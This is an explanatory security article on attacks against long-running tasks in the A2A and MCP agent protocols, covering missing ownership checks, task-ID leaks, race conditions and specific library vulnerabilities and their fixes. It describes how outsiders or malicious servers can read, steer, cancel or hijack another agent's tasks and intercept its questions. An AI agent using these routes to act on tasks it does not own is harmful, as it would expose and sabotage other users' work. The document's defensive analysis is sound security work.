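# Attacks on Long-Running Agent Tasks: Cancellation, Input Requests, Polling and Race Conditions

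## Tasks, their states and who may act on them

Software agents hand work to one another, and much of it takes longer than a single network request can stay open. In a long-running agent task, one program (the client) requests a job and another (the server) carries it out over minutes or days. Meanwhile, further requests read the job's progress, answer its questions or cancel it. Attacks on long-running tasks misuse these further requests. An outsider may read the result, plant an answer or stop the job. A dishonest server may use its questions to extract something from the client. Two legitimate requests may also interfere with each other and produce the wrong outcome.

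Two open protocols define such tasks. Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another agent whose tools, memory and plans it cannot see. Google released the protocol in April 2025 and two months later handed it over to the Linux Foundation (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source. Most tool calls return at once, but when one does not, MCP's Tasks extension lets the server reply with a task instead of a result. An agent often uses both, accepting a job over A2A and calling tools over MCP to complete it.

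The Model Context Protocol overview of the extension gives four reasons not to hold the connection open until the work finishes. Many clients, and the proxies between client and server, cut off a connection after a few seconds. A client that crashes cannot resume where it left off. The caller cannot see the work's progress, and a server that needs a decision halfway through has no convenient way to request one.

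The client is the program that delegates work, and the server is the program that does it, though an agent in the middle of a chain is both. The server keeps a record called a task, which outlives the request that created it and holds a state, messages and eventually a result. The server also generates a task ID, a string that later requests use to identify the task. The task's owner is the authenticated user or agent for whom the server created it. A2A can also group related tasks into a context, which has its own contextId, so that a later task can draw on an earlier conversation.

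### One task from start to finish

*Tasks*, the specification for a Model Context Protocol extension, uses the example of a trivial tool that greets the user by name and must ask for it. When the client calls the tool, the server immediately replies with a task ID, the state "working", a lifetime of one hour and a suggested interval of five seconds between checks. The server must not send this reply until it has stored the task durably enough for a read of the new ID to succeed.

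The client then polls, repeatedly asking the server for the task's state and result. For a while the server replies "working". When the tool needs the name, the server changes the state to "input_required", and the next poll returns the question "Please enter your name." under a key that identifies it. If the client polls again before the user answers, it gets the same question and must recognise the key to avoid asking the user twice.

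The user types "Luca". The client sends an update with the task ID, the key and the answer, and the server returns an empty acknowledgement. The task later goes back to "working", and a final poll returns "completed" with the greeting.

A2A's specification has a similar example with more at stake. A client asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent pauses the task to ask for the origin and destination. The client replies "From San Francisco to New York" in an ordinary message that includes the task ID. Whoever sends that message chooses the destination. The task ID only identifies the booking, so the server must check separately whether the sender is allowed to answer.

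Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the A2A data format, lists nine values for a task's state, while MCP has five. The table shows how the two sets correspond. A terminal state is one that a task cannot leave.

| A2A state | MCP state | Meaning | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| submitted | none (a new task usually starts as working) | The server has acknowledged the job | No |
| working | working | Work is under way | No |
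| input-required | input_required | Paused until the client answers a question | No |
| auth-required | none | Paused until someone supplies a permission or credential | No |
| completed | completed | Finished with a result | Yes |
| failed | failed | Ended with an error | Yes |
| canceled | cancelled | Stopped before completion | Yes |
| rejected | none | The server declined the job, at the start or later | Yes |
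| unspecified | none | Unknown state; a placeholder in the data format | Not defined |

The states correspond less closely than their shared names suggest. MCP uses "failed" only for errors in the protocol exchange itself. If a tool runs and then reports its own error, the task ends as "completed", and a client that checks only the state will treat it as a success. Vendors add further differences. According to its developer documentation, Corti reports both "rejected" and "auth-required" as "failed" on one of its two A2A interfaces, so a client using that interface sees a task that is waiting for a credential as one that has ended.

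The terminal column matters for security because not even the owner can restart a task in a terminal state. An A2A server must refuse further messages to a completed, failed, cancelled or rejected task, so if an attacker ends a task, the owner has to start again.

### What each later request exposes

Once a task exists, five kinds of request can act on it.

| Operation | In A2A | In MCP's Tasks extension | What an outsider gains |
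|---|---|---|---|
| Read | GetTask | tasks/get | Disclosure |
| List | ListTasks | none | Disclosure, including the IDs of other tasks |
| Subscribe | SubscribeToTask, or a registered webhook | subscriptions/listen | Disclosure that continues as the work proceeds |
| Answer | SendMessage with a task ID | tasks/update | Steering |
| Cancel | CancelTask | tasks/cancel | Sabotage |

Reading a task returns much more than its progress. In A2A, the reply contains the task's outputs and can include its message history. In MCP, it contains the full result of a completed task or every open question for a paused one. An outsider who reads the flight booking task while it is paused learns what information the agent is waiting for.

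An attacker who can list tasks doesn't need to know their IDs beforehand. A2A's list request returns up to 100 tasks per page and can filter them by state. If a server doesn't restrict the list to the caller's own tasks, an outsider could request only those in "input-required", the state in which a task can accept a planted answer. MCP's extension has no list request, so attackers can't find tasks this way.

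Of the five actions, subscribing is the hardest for a task's owner to notice, because an eavesdropper's stream doesn't change the owner's. An A2A server may send updates on one task to several clients at once, so that members of a team can watch the same job. Every stream receives the same events in the same order, and closing one does not affect the others. A2A also lets a client register a webhook, an address to which the server posts each update. The registration stays in force until the task completes or someone deletes it. MCP's notifications carry the whole task each time, including the result.

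An outsider who can answer a task's questions can steer its work. A2A servers may accept new messages in any state that is not terminal, so an attacker does not always have to wait for a question. MCP ties each answer to an open question, and servers should ignore a second answer to the same question. If the outsider answers first, the owner's answer therefore has no effect, though the owner would still receive the usual empty acknowledgement.

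Cancelling a task may destroy work in progress. Cancellation is cooperative in both protocols, meaning that the server may honour a request late or not at all. According to *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), an analysis by the AI security company Mindgard, if a server checks only the task ID, anyone who holds an MCP task's ID can read the task, subscribe to it, answer its input requests and cancel it.

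### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines whether that caller may perform a specific action on a specific task. A server needs both, but it can authenticate callers correctly and still lack authorisation checks.

A flaw in the Python library for MCP servers had this form. The library grouped a client's requests into a session with an ID. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, affected versions routed each request by its session ID without verifying that the caller had created the session. An attacker could log in with a valid bearer token (a credential that works for whoever holds it), supply someone else's session ID, and inject messages into that person's session. MITRE's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) records a companion flaw in which the same check was missing for tasks.

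Developers can easily leave out an access check, which tests whether a particular caller may perform a particular operation on a particular task, partly because ordinary permission systems appear to cover it. Google Cloud's reference lists the same two OAuth scopes for reading, listing and cancelling A2A tasks, and either one is enough. (An OAuth scope is a label on an access token that specifies what the token can be used for.) Such a scope lets a caller use the operation but doesn't specify a task. A server that checks only the scope has established that Alice may cancel tasks, but not whose tasks she may cancel.

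A2A's specification requires authorisation checks on every request but lets each server set the policy, which may depend on user, role, project or organisation. "Outsider" here therefore means anyone the server's policy excludes, which may not include a colleague who reads a task in a shared project. A2A's Java library added a hook for per-user task authorisation only in version 1.1.0, as WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) announced in June. For such a hook to work, the server must know who is calling. The JavaScript sample server in Ghumare's guide runs with a setting called "noAuthentication", which is fine for a demonstration on one machine but in production would leave an ownership check with no identity to compare.

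In A2A, "authorisation" can also mean permission for an agent to take some step outside the task. A task in "auth-required" has stopped because the agent needs this permission. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from AGNTCY, a project on agent identity, gives the example of restarting a payments service in production. Permission to read that task should not imply permission to approve the restart. AGNTCY also reports that A2A's current draft forbids agents to treat the change to "auth-required" as approval for any operation.

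### The attackers

The most ordinary attacker is another authenticated client, perhaps another customer of the same service. Authentication does not stop this client because it has a legitimate account on the same server. It sends well-formed requests about tasks that belong to someone else. Its main obstacle is learning the task IDs, and an unrestricted list request reveals them.

A malicious server is harder to defend against because it is a legitimate party to the task. It sees whatever the client sends, writes the questions and reports the state, truthfully or not, so access checks on the server do not protect the client. An intermediary agent holds a similar position on two sides, because it acts as a server to the agent that delegated the task to it and as a client to the agent it delegates to. A2A lets an intermediary pass an authorisation request upwards by pausing its own task, which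 can create a chain of paused tasks. If the parties have agreed to send the credential back down through the same messages, every agent along the chain can see it unless they encrypt it for the agent that requested it. A2A recommends binding the credential to that agent so that the others cannot use it.

The remaining attacker is someone who has found a leaked task ID. Mindgard lists logs, support tickets and pasted stack traces as places where IDs end up, and adds that an ID in a language model's context may spread in ways that are harder to contain. The protocols also put the ID in exposed places. A2A's web interface includes it in the request URL, as in "/tasks/task-123", and web servers routinely log URLs. MCP clients that use HTTP must copy it into a header so that load balancers can route the request, and clients should also save it to durable storage so they can resume after a crash.

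How much access a leaked task ID gives depends on the server. MCP permits servers to use task IDs as bearer tokens, and requires IDs that a third party cannot guess. If a server relies on the ID alone, anyone who finds it has the same access to the task as its owner. If the server also requires a login but never checks that the caller is the owner, the finder needs only an account of their own. They are then in the position of the authenticated client described above, except that they already have the ID. If the server has a proper access check, the ID alone does not give access to the task.

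### Race conditions

Some failures can occur without an outsider. One is a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the order in which nearly simultaneous requests take effect. Suppose a flight booking pauses for confirmation, and one colleague confirms it just as another cancels it. If the server checks the task's state for both requests before it records a change for either, it finds the task paused both times and accepts both requests. It may then buy the ticket and mark the task as cancelled.

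Both colleagues were authorized to act, so an access check would have passed both requests. The server also needs a transition check, which tests whether the task's current state allows the requested change. A2A provides an error for the simple case, in which a cancel request arrives after the task has finished. The booking is harder because each request was valid when the server checked it.

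## April 2025 to March 2026: the first task designs and their access rules

### A2A's first methods

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with a draft specification and more than 50 partner companies. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) set out five design principles, including "secure by default" and support for long-running tasks, which could take hours or even days when people are involved. In its worked example, a manager's agent has other agents find candidates for a software job and later brings in another to run background checks. The results are personal data about people who take no part in the exchange, so it matters who else can read that task.

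The security principle mostly concerned authentication. The announcement promised authentication and authorisation "with parity to OpenAPI's authentication schemes". OpenAPI is a standard format for describing web interfaces. Its schemes cover how a client proves its identity, for example with an API key or an OAuth token, but not which tasks the client may then access.

The first version of A2A had few methods. Glama's *a2a docs*, a copy of Google's early documentation, lists methods for sending, getting and cancelling a task, setting and reading its push notification address, and resubscribing to its stream of updates. A client could not yet list tasks. According to the early A2A Protocol repository, a client answered a paused task by sending another message with the same task ID through tasks/send, the method that had created the task. The client also chose the task ID.

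This combination was fragile because a message would steer an existing job instead of starting a new one if its ID was already in use. If one customer named a task "report-1" and another later picked the same name, a server with no ownership check would add the second customer's opening message to the first customer's task. This could happen by accident if both clients used the same simple naming scheme.

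Starting with version 0.2.1 of A2A, from May 2025, the server chose the task ID. That version also renamed the sending method to message/send and added the "rejected" and "auth-required" states. To read, cancel or resubscribe to a task, a caller still needed only the task ID and the credentials in the HTTP headers. The task format has no field for an owner, so the server had to compare those credentials with its own records to check whether the caller owned the task.

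Specifications of this kind use capitalised words with fixed meanings. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for a good reason, and MAY a free choice. Version 0.2.1 used MUST for authenticating every request but not for authorisation. It made the server responsible for authorisation, called the logic "implementation-specific", and listed four things on which a server MAY base its decision: the skill requested, the action attempted, data access policies and OAuth scopes. Task ownership was not on the list, though a data access policy could include it.

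That left open an attack through the push notification method, which "sets or updates" a task's webhook address. If a server let a stranger call the method, the stranger could replace the owner's address with their own and receive the updates instead of the owner.

### An early threat model

In threat modelling, analysts list what an attacker could do to each part of a system. Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for A2A in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, while the protocol's launch methods were still in use. They used MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying AI model up to the ecosystem in which agents interact. They identified ten threats, three of which concern the task lifecycle. Most of the ten involve forged or poisoned Agent Cards (the public files in which agents describe themselves),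 fake servers, malformed messages, stolen tokens and compromised software dependencies.

In a task replay, an attacker captures a valid tasks/send request and sends it again, so the server does the job twice. Habler and colleagues recommend putting a nonce (a value used only once) in every request, checking timestamps, and designing tasks so that a repeat has no further effect. The nonce was important under the launch design because a server could not simply refuse task IDs it had seen before, since every legitimate answer to a paused task also arrived with a known ID. Habler and colleagues describe only duplicated jobs, but the same attack would work on answers. Someone who had captured a "yes" could replay it when the task paused again with a different question.

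In cross-agent task escalation, a malicious agent surveys the available Agent Cards and submits tasks with forged credentials to reach data it should not see. The recommended defences include strict authentication and authorisation, and validating credentials "for every task". These stop a caller who lies about its identity, but they are less effective against a customer who logs in with valid credentials and then supplies another customer's task ID.

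The insider threat comes closest to sabotage. A privileged user or agent manipulates a task's state transitions, or turns off logging, to hide unauthorised actions. Habler and colleagues propose role-based permissions, logs that reveal tampering, and dividing duties among staff. But this insider already has power over the server, and none of the ten threats describes an ordinary client that polls, cancels or answers a task belonging to someone else.

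The paper's two case studies mention tampering with task state and "replay or hijacking", but do not identify which requests would cause them. The paper recommends granting access by skill and by tool, for example with a scope for read-only skills, but scopes do not determine whose tasks a client may access. Its advice on availability is more concrete, with recommended limits on requests, open streams per client and how long idle streams may last.

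All of this describes a draft protocol, and Habler and colleagues advised repeating the exercise as A2A changed. But several of the gaps they identified concern requests that were already in the draft, including cancelling a task by its ID, which was there from the start.

### MCP's proposal of October 2025

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no tasks when A2A launched. Surbhi Bansal and Luca Chang proposed adding them on 20 October 2025 in SEP-1686, a numbered proposal to change the protocol. Their use cases came from Amazon and its customers. Drug researchers wanted to run molecular analyses that took hours, and engineers wanted to migrate code across many repositories.

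Developers had been working around slow tools by splitting each into one tool that started the job, one that returned its status and one that returned its result, and relying on the language model to call them in the right order. The model sometimes stopped polling, and one team found that it made up job names unless it had listed the real ones first. SEP-1686 moved polling from the model to the application around it. This was a reliability fix, but it also improved security, because on a shared server with no ownership check, an invented job name that matched a real one would have returned another user's work.

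The proposal and the specification that followed it differ in ways that affect access. SEP-1686 let the client generate the task ID, as A2A had at launch, so that a client could safely retry a request. If the connection drops before the server replies, the client can send the same ID again, and the server recognises the duplicate and refuses it, so the job runs once. If the server generates the ID, a client that receives no reply cannot tell whether the task exists, and a second attempt may start a second job.

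The proposal's sample error for a duplicate reads "Task ID already exists", followed by the ID, so anyone could test whether an ID was in use by trying to create a task with it. This is an existence leak, a difference in error messages that reveals whether a task ID is real. It does not give access to the task, but it lets an attacker sort real IDs from guesses before trying anything else.

SEP-1686's access rules were recommendations. A server SHOULD bind each task to the session that created it and to the caller's authentication, and SHOULD reject others' attempts to get the task, list it or fetch its result. The rules covered neither the proposal's request for deleting a task nor cancellation, which worked through a notification that referred to the original request instead of the task. A server that followed every recommendation could therefore have stopped strangers from reading a task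 but let them delete it.

### The rules in the November specification

The version of MCP dated 25 November 2025 introduced tasks as an experimental feature with four requests. A client reads a task's state with tasks/get and fetches its result with tasks/result, which the server holds open until the task ends. The other two requests are tasks/list and tasks/cancel. The server now generates the task ID, which fixed the duplicate-ID leak but removed the safe retry.

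The security section of the Model Context Protocol text begins from the danger that anyone who can "guess or obtain a task ID" might read or manipulate tasks they did not create. Its main rules are these:

| Subject | Strength | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | MUST | If the caller has an authorisation context, "bind tasks to said context" |
| Other callers | MUST | "reject tasks/get, tasks/result, and tasks/cancel requests" from another context |
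| Lists | MUST | Return "only tasks associated with the requestor's authorization context" |
| IDs where binding is unavailable | MUST | Generate "cryptographically secure task IDs" that resist guessing |
| Missing binding | SHOULD | "document this limitation clearly" |
| Lists where callers are unidentifiable | SHOULD NOT | Offer tasks/list at all |
| Rate limits | SHOULD | "implement rate limiting on task operations" |
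| Retention | SHOULD | Enforce "maximum ttl durations" and clean up expired tasks promptly |
| Volume | SHOULD | Limit how many tasks one caller can run at once |

The specification changed binding from a SHOULD in the proposal to a MUST and added cancellation to the protected requests. SEP-1686 is still marked "Final" with its weaker wording, so a developer who reads the proposal instead of the specification will misunderstand what MCP required from November.

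However, the MUST applies only when an authorisation context is provided. Some MCP servers run on one person's computer or over a connection that has no login. For these, the specification relies instead on the ID being secret.

Random task IDs are very hard to guess. A version 4 UUID, a common format, contains 122 random bits, which gives about 5.3 × 10³⁶ values. An attacker making a million guesses a second at a server with a million live tasks would need, on average, more than 10¹⁷ years to hit one. If the server numbers its tasks in sequence, an attacker limited to a thousand guesses a second can try a million IDs in about 17 minutes. Rate limits therefore matter most where IDs are predictable. Neither random IDs nor rate limits protect a task whose ID has leaked.

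The rule against offering lists follows from another rule in the same text, under which any task that a caller can get by ID MUST also appear in that caller's list. On a server that cannot identify callers, anyone can get any task whose ID they know, so a list that followed this rule would contain every task on the server and reveal all their unguessable IDs.

The specification does not define "authorization context". The obvious reading is the logged-in user, but a server could also tie a task to one application or one access token. If it uses the token and the token expires overnight, the owner may be unable to access the task with a new one. The opposite mistake, making the context too broad, is easier to miss. An agent that serves a hundred people may connect to an MCP server through a single account, so that all of them share one context. The server will then correctly let any request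 from that account cancel any of their tasks, and only the agent can prevent one user from interfering with another's.

In this design, a server could also delegate a task to the client, such as a long job for the client's language model. The client then ran the task, so the binding rules applied to the client. A developer who assumed that only servers needed access checks would have missed this.

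Cancelling another user's task could delete its data as well as leave the work unfinished. A server MUST mark the task "cancelled" before it replies to a valid cancel request, and it MAY delete the task immediately afterwards. The specification warns clients to fetch anything they need before they cancel, but this doesn't help an owner whose task somebody else has cancelled. That owner would have to rely on the server's logs, and the recommended logs cover creation, completion and retrieval but not cancellation.

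Each task has a lifetime, the "ttl", after which the server MAY delete the task whatever its state. The proposal counted this time from completion, but the specification counts it from creation. A server without binding should consider short lifetimes so that a leaked ID soon stops working. But a two-hour analysis needs a lifetime of at least two hours plus however long the client takes to collect the result, so longer tasks stay exposed for longer.

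The November design had no separate request for answering a paused task. The client called tasks/result to receive the server's question, then replied as it would to any other question from the server. The access rule protects the question, since a stranger's tasks/result call MUST fail, but it does not specifically address who may send the reply.

### A2A 1.0 and its rule for every request

A2A added the list request, ListTasks, in version 1.0 in March 2026. Before then, according to an Agentic AI Foundation guide, a client that "lost its task IDs had lost the work". A client can now recover its task IDs, and an operator can build a console that shows every running job.

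ListTasks also made a missing access check far more damaging. The response omits a task's outputs by default, but the caller can set a flag to include them and can also request message history. The server sorts tasks by most recent update, and the caller can filter for tasks that have changed since a given time. If a server didn't restrict ListTasks, an outsider could download other customers' results a hundred tasks at a time, then return later for only the new ones.

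Under the access rules in Section 13.1 of A2A's specification, servers MUST implement authorisation checks "on every A2A Protocol Operations request". A server MUST verify that the client has access to a task before returning it, cancelling it, subscribing the client to it or managing its push notifications. ListTasks MUST return only tasks visible to the authenticated client, even when the client supplies no filter.

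That walk-through omits sending a message to an existing task, the one request an outsider could use to redirect the work. The general rule does cover this request, and the separate entry for SendMessage provides a "not found" error for tasks that are "not accessible" to the caller. But a developer who used the named operations as a checklist would leave only this request unprotected. The section also covers contexts only briefly, a gap that researchers exploited in September 2026.

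Section 13.1 requires servers to limit "results" to what the caller may access, and the sensible reading is that this covers the count of tasks as well as the list. Each list response includes a "totalSize" field, which gives the number of tasks available before the server divides them into pages. A server might filter the tasks correctly but still calculate this number from the whole database. A customer with three tasks would then see a total of, say, 4,812 and could watch a competitor's workload rise and fall.

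### Hiding whether a task exists

Section 13.1 also requires the access check to come before any database query or other operation that could reveal the existence of a task the caller cannot access.

The order of a server's checks matters, for example, when a client tries to cancel a task. A2A has one error for a task that does not exist and another, TaskNotCancelableError, for a task that has already finished. If a server checks the task's state before the caller's access, a stranger can send cancel requests for a series of IDs and compare the errors. The server returns "not found" for an invented ID but "not cancelable" for someone else's finished task, so the stranger learns that the second ID is real without passing an access check. If the server checks access first, it returns the same reply to both requests.

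The rule prohibits only queries that could leak whether a task exists. Taken literally, it seems impossible to follow, because a server usually has to look up a task to find its owner. But a server can use a single query to search for a task that has the given ID and that the caller may access. The query returns nothing both when the task does not exist and when it belongs to someone else, so the code that writes the reply cannot reveal which is the case.

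Under the specification, servers also MUST NOT reveal the existence of resources that the client is not authorised to access, and SHOULD NOT distinguish between "does not exist" and "not authorized". Version 0.2.1 described the "not found" error as covering tasks that were not "existing or active". Version 1.0 uses "existing or accessible" instead, so the error can also cover tasks that exist but that the client is not allowed to access.

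An example elsewhere in the specification undermines this. For authorisation errors, it suggests HTTP status 403, "Forbidden", with "Attempting to access a task created by another user" as a typical case. A developer who follows that example and returns 404 for IDs that do not exist will reveal which task IDs are real, which the rules prohibit. Under the rule on resource errors, a "not found" error MUST cover both cases, so 404 is the safer choice for both.

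This secrecy can cause problems for honest clients. "Not found" can mean that the ID is wrong, that the server has deleted an old task, or that the client has logged in with the wrong account. Owners who get this reply after their credentials change may think the job is lost and start it again. Rerunning a report wastes money, and repeating a payment could be worse. Servers can reduce the problem by recording the true reason in a log for the operator and leaving it out of the reply.

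### Whether A2A 1.0 has authorisation

Section 13.1 of A2A version 1.0.0 requires authorisation checks on every request. AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*, a guide from a company that sells authorisation software, seems to contradict this by stating that the version "deliberately omits built-in authorization".

The disagreement is about what counts as built in. Section 7.5 leaves authorisation logic "implementation-specific", much as version 0.2.1 did, and section 13.1 lets each server define the boundaries it enforces. A2A therefore supplies no policy language, standard set of roles or component that makes the decision. AuthZed is right in that sense, and right to warn that broad OAuth scopes do not fill the gap. But A2A does require servers to make authorisation decisions, so "omits built-in authorization" does not mean that checks are optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*,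 a vendor's guide to running A2A behind a network gateway, likewise says that the protocol defines security responsibilities without prescribing "one authorization product or policy language".

Leaving the access policy open is defensible because only the server's operator knows whether a task belongs to a person, a team or a company. A protocol that fixed one access model would not suit both a hospital that wants only one doctor to see a patient's record and an engineering team that wants anyone on call to be able to cancel a runaway deployment.

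Compliance with A2A version 1.0 establishes only that an agent has authorisation boundaries, not what they are. A server could let every logged-in client see and cancel every task, check each request against that policy, and arguably satisfy the wording of section 13.1. Operators SHOULD document their authorisation model, but they don't have to. A customer would therefore need to find out what an agent's boundaries are before sending it confidential work.

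An A2A server can advertise a "tenant" value for one of its interfaces, and the client must then repeat that value in every request. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the value may stand for a customer, a workspace, an agent or any other routing key. A gateway can use it to route requests. But the client reads the value from the server's Agent Card and supplies it itself, so a server that treats it as proof of who is calling lets the caller choose its own access.

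### The two sets of rules compared

The table compares MCP's experimental tasks of November 2025 with section 13.1 and the related error rules of A2A 1.0.

| Question | MCP, November 2025 | A2A 1.0, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When must the server check access? | When the caller has an authorisation context | On every request |
| What sets the boundary? | The task's authorisation context, which the text does not define | The server's own policy, which it SHOULD document |
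| Reading | MUST reject other contexts | MUST verify access |
| Listing | MUST show only tasks from the caller's context | MUST show only tasks visible to the client |
| Cancelling | MUST reject other contexts | MUST verify access |
| Answering a paused task | No dedicated request and no specific rule | Covered only by the general rule |
| Subscribing and webhooks | No such request for tasks | MUST verify access |
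| Hiding a task's existence | No specific rule | MUST NOT reveal it; the access check comes first |
| Rate limits on task requests | SHOULD | Not in section 13.1 |
| Maximum retention | SHOULD | Not in section 13.1 |

MCP's rule is narrower than A2A's but easier to test. If two callers plainly have different authorisation contexts and one can cancel the other's task, the server has violated a MUST requirement. On an A2A server, the same result might be a flaw or a deliberate policy for a shared project, and an outside tester couldn't tell which without knowing the policy.

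A2A protects better against revealing whether a task exists. MCP's error messages can reveal this, even though the protocol uses a single error code, −32602, for both task IDs that do not exist and attempts to cancel a finished task. Servers SHOULD also send informative messages with the code, and the specification gives separate examples for a missing task, an expired one and one that has already ended. It does not prescribe an error for a task in another context, so a developer who writes "this task belongs to another user" confirms that the ID is real without breaking any explicit rule.

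Neither MCP nor A2A has a standard field for the owner in its task records. An MCP record contains an ID, a state, timestamps, a lifetime and a suggested polling interval. An A2A record contains an ID, a context, a state, outputs, history and optional metadata. The server has to store the owner itself. If it doesn't, the owner can still create, read and cancel a task normally. The omission shows only when a second account tries the first account's task ID, so tests with a single user will never catch it. The Python library for MCP servers implemented the November design without an ownership check.

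## July 2026: servers that let one client read and cancel another's tasks

This omission was published on 15 July 2026 as CVE-2026-52870 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. The flaw was in versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1 of the MCP Python SDK, the protocol's official Python library for building clients and servers. MITRE classes it as "Missing Authorization" and lists its severity as 7.6 out of 10, which counts as high. An attacker with ordinary access to the server could exploit it over the network without any mistake by the victim. The score is based on serious harm to the confidentiality of the tasks and limited harm to their integrity and availability.

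The flaw affected only servers that called enable_tasks() and served more than one client, so most servers built with the library were probably safe. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026), developers can rule out the problem by searching their code for that name. Developers who wrote their own task handlers (the functions that respond to each type of request) were exposed only if they left out the same check.

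Model Context Protocol's *Server Task Implementation*, the library's guide for developers, presents enable_tasks() as the simplest way to support tasks. The call creates an in-memory store, installs handlers for listing tasks, reading their state, fetching their results and cancelling them, and tells clients that the server supports tasks. Developers who used it did not have to write the code where an ownership check belongs, and the library's code omitted that check, so every such server lacked it.

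### A store that knew only task IDs

The store held all clients' tasks together, and when a request arrived, the handler looked up the task by its ID and acted on it. It could not compare the caller with the task's creator because the library had never recorded which session (one client's connection to the server) had created the task. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification that the library implemented already required servers to bind tasks to the caller's authorisation context where one existed.

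Nor could the store rely on secret IDs, because the library's list handler returned every task to any client that asked.

With a task's ID, the stranger could read its status message, which tools use to report progress, such as how many records they have fetched. If a tool crashed, the library copied the error text into the same field, and error text can include file paths or fragments of the data that caused the crash. The stranger could also retrieve the finished result with another request.

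The stranger could also cancel the task. The library's cancel handler changed only the recorded status, so the tool had to check for cancellation from time to time. A tool that didn't check would keep working after the task's owner had seen the task end.

### Questions that disappeared when a stranger read them

Reading another client's task could also disrupt it. When a tool needed an answer from the user, the library queued the question until a client called tasks/result, then delivered it to that client and removed it from the queue. According to OSV, if another client fetched the question first, the client that had created the task never received it.

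One example in the library's guide is a tool that asks "Delete these files?" before it continues. If a stranger's request reaches the server first and collects that question, the owner's client can still see that the task is in "input_required", but its own tasks/result call stays open without receiving the question. The user sees no prompt while the tool waits for an answer, so the server appears to have stalled.

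Queues commonly remove a message when they deliver it. MCP's TypeScript library has a similar queue, and Model Context Protocol's *Class InMemoryTaskMessageQueue* describes a method that "removes and returns the first message". This prevents the same question from appearing twice when only the owner can read the queue. But if other clients can read it too, each read changes the task by removing a message, so restricting only cancellation does not protect the task.

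Some questions also contain a link. In one of the guide's examples, a tool sends the user to a web address to authorise access to GitHub, and the guide suggests the same method for payments. A stranger who fetched that question would get the link, and the owner would not. Whether the stranger could use the link would depend on the checks made by the site it opens. A tool can also ask the client's language model to write something, and that message contains the prompt and any private data the tool put in it.

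OSV does not list answering another client's question among the consequences. A stranger could keep the task's owner from seeing "Delete these files?", but that is less power than being able to reply "yes". MCP's later Tasks extension repeats open questions on every poll, so a stranger who reads one learns what it says but does not keep the owner from seeing it.

### The fix and the tasks it leaves open

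In version 1.27.2, the library's run_task() function adds a marker for the current session to the ID of each task it creates. The default handlers compare this marker with the caller's session. A client that tries to read or cancel another session's task gets "task not found", which does not confirm that the ID is real. The list handler returns only the caller's own tasks.

A stranger who finds a complete ID cannot get past this check by replacing the marker with their own, because the store looks up the whole ID and an altered one matches no task. Many production servers need to replace the library's in-memory store with a database. Any such store already saves the ID, so putting the marker there meant developers didn't have to change each store to add a separate owner field.

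However, some task IDs have no marker. According to OSV, these include the IDs of tasks for which the developer chose an ID explicitly and tasks that the developer wrote straight to the store. Model Context Protocol adds tasks on servers in stateless mode, where every request gets a new session, so a marker would lock the owner out on the next request. The library leaves all these tasks out of its lists because their IDs don't show who owns them, but anyone with the exact ID can still read or cancel them.

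The guide therefore advises developers to treat unmarked IDs as capabilities, strings that give access to whoever holds them. It recommends making the IDs too random to guess, sharing them only with the intended recipient and keeping the tasks' lifetimes short. But a developer may want an ID to match an invoice or order number so that another system can find the task, and such numbers are easy to guess. The library now discourages developers from passing their own IDs to run_task().

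The fix can also lock owners out of their own tasks, because it ties each task to a session rather than a user. A client that reconnects gets a new session and can no longer reach the tasks it created in the old one, even though surviving a lost connection is one of the main reasons to use tasks. The Model Context Protocol proposal to remove sessions reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call and that web clients typically open one per page load. Almost no clients resume an old session after a disconnect. A user who reloads the page while waiting for a report could therefore lose access to it and be unable to cancel the job.

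A later change made this more likely. According to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.30.0 of the library, released on 7 September, closes a session after 30 minutes with nothing in progress unless the developer turns this off. The library's own client avoids the problem by keeping a stream open. But another client might start a two-hour job, disconnect, return an hour later in a new session and get "task not found" for its own task.

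For servers with logins, the better repair is to write handlers that compare users instead of sessions. A task's owner can then return to it from another device or after a restart, and the check is closer to the authorisation context in MCP's specification. The guide describes how to replace each of the four default handlers.

### Injecting messages into a session

Tying tasks to sessions works only if one client cannot act inside another's session. Before version 1.27.2, CVE-2026-52869 let a client send messages in any session whose ID it knew. If the maintainers had fixed only the task handlers, such a message would have passed the new marker check because it came from the right session. Version 1.27.2 fixed both flaws.

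OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) gives the session flaw a severity of 7.1. Session IDs were random, so an attacker first had to find one in a log or by observing network traffic. The task flaw scored higher partly because its list handler meant an attacker didn't have to find an ID this way. When an attacker injected a message into a session, the server sent the reply to the attacker on Streamable HTTP but to the victim on the older SSE transport.

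The fixed library records who opened each session and gives anyone else the same 404 error it gives for a session that does not exist. It identifies the caller by the OAuth client (the application that obtained the token) and, if the server supplies them, by the token's issuer and subject (usually the user). If the server does not supply the subject, people who share one OAuth client, as on a gateway, can still enter one another's sessions.

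### AgenticMail's exposed task IDs

AgenticMail gives AI agents email addresses and phone numbers and lets them assign tasks to one another. Its designers intended the task ID to be a capability, so that any agent that knew it could act on the task. This design can be reasonable because one agent can hand a job to another by passing on the ID, and the server needs no list of permissions.

Here, two other features exposed the task IDs. Any logged-in agent could look up other agents' names in a directory, then use a name to request that agent's pending and claimed tasks. The reply included the task IDs and contents. OSV's *CVE-2026-57494* (2026) concludes that the ID "effectively stops being a secret capability". An attacker with an ordinary agent's API key could read another agent's tasks and claim them, complete them or mark them as failed.

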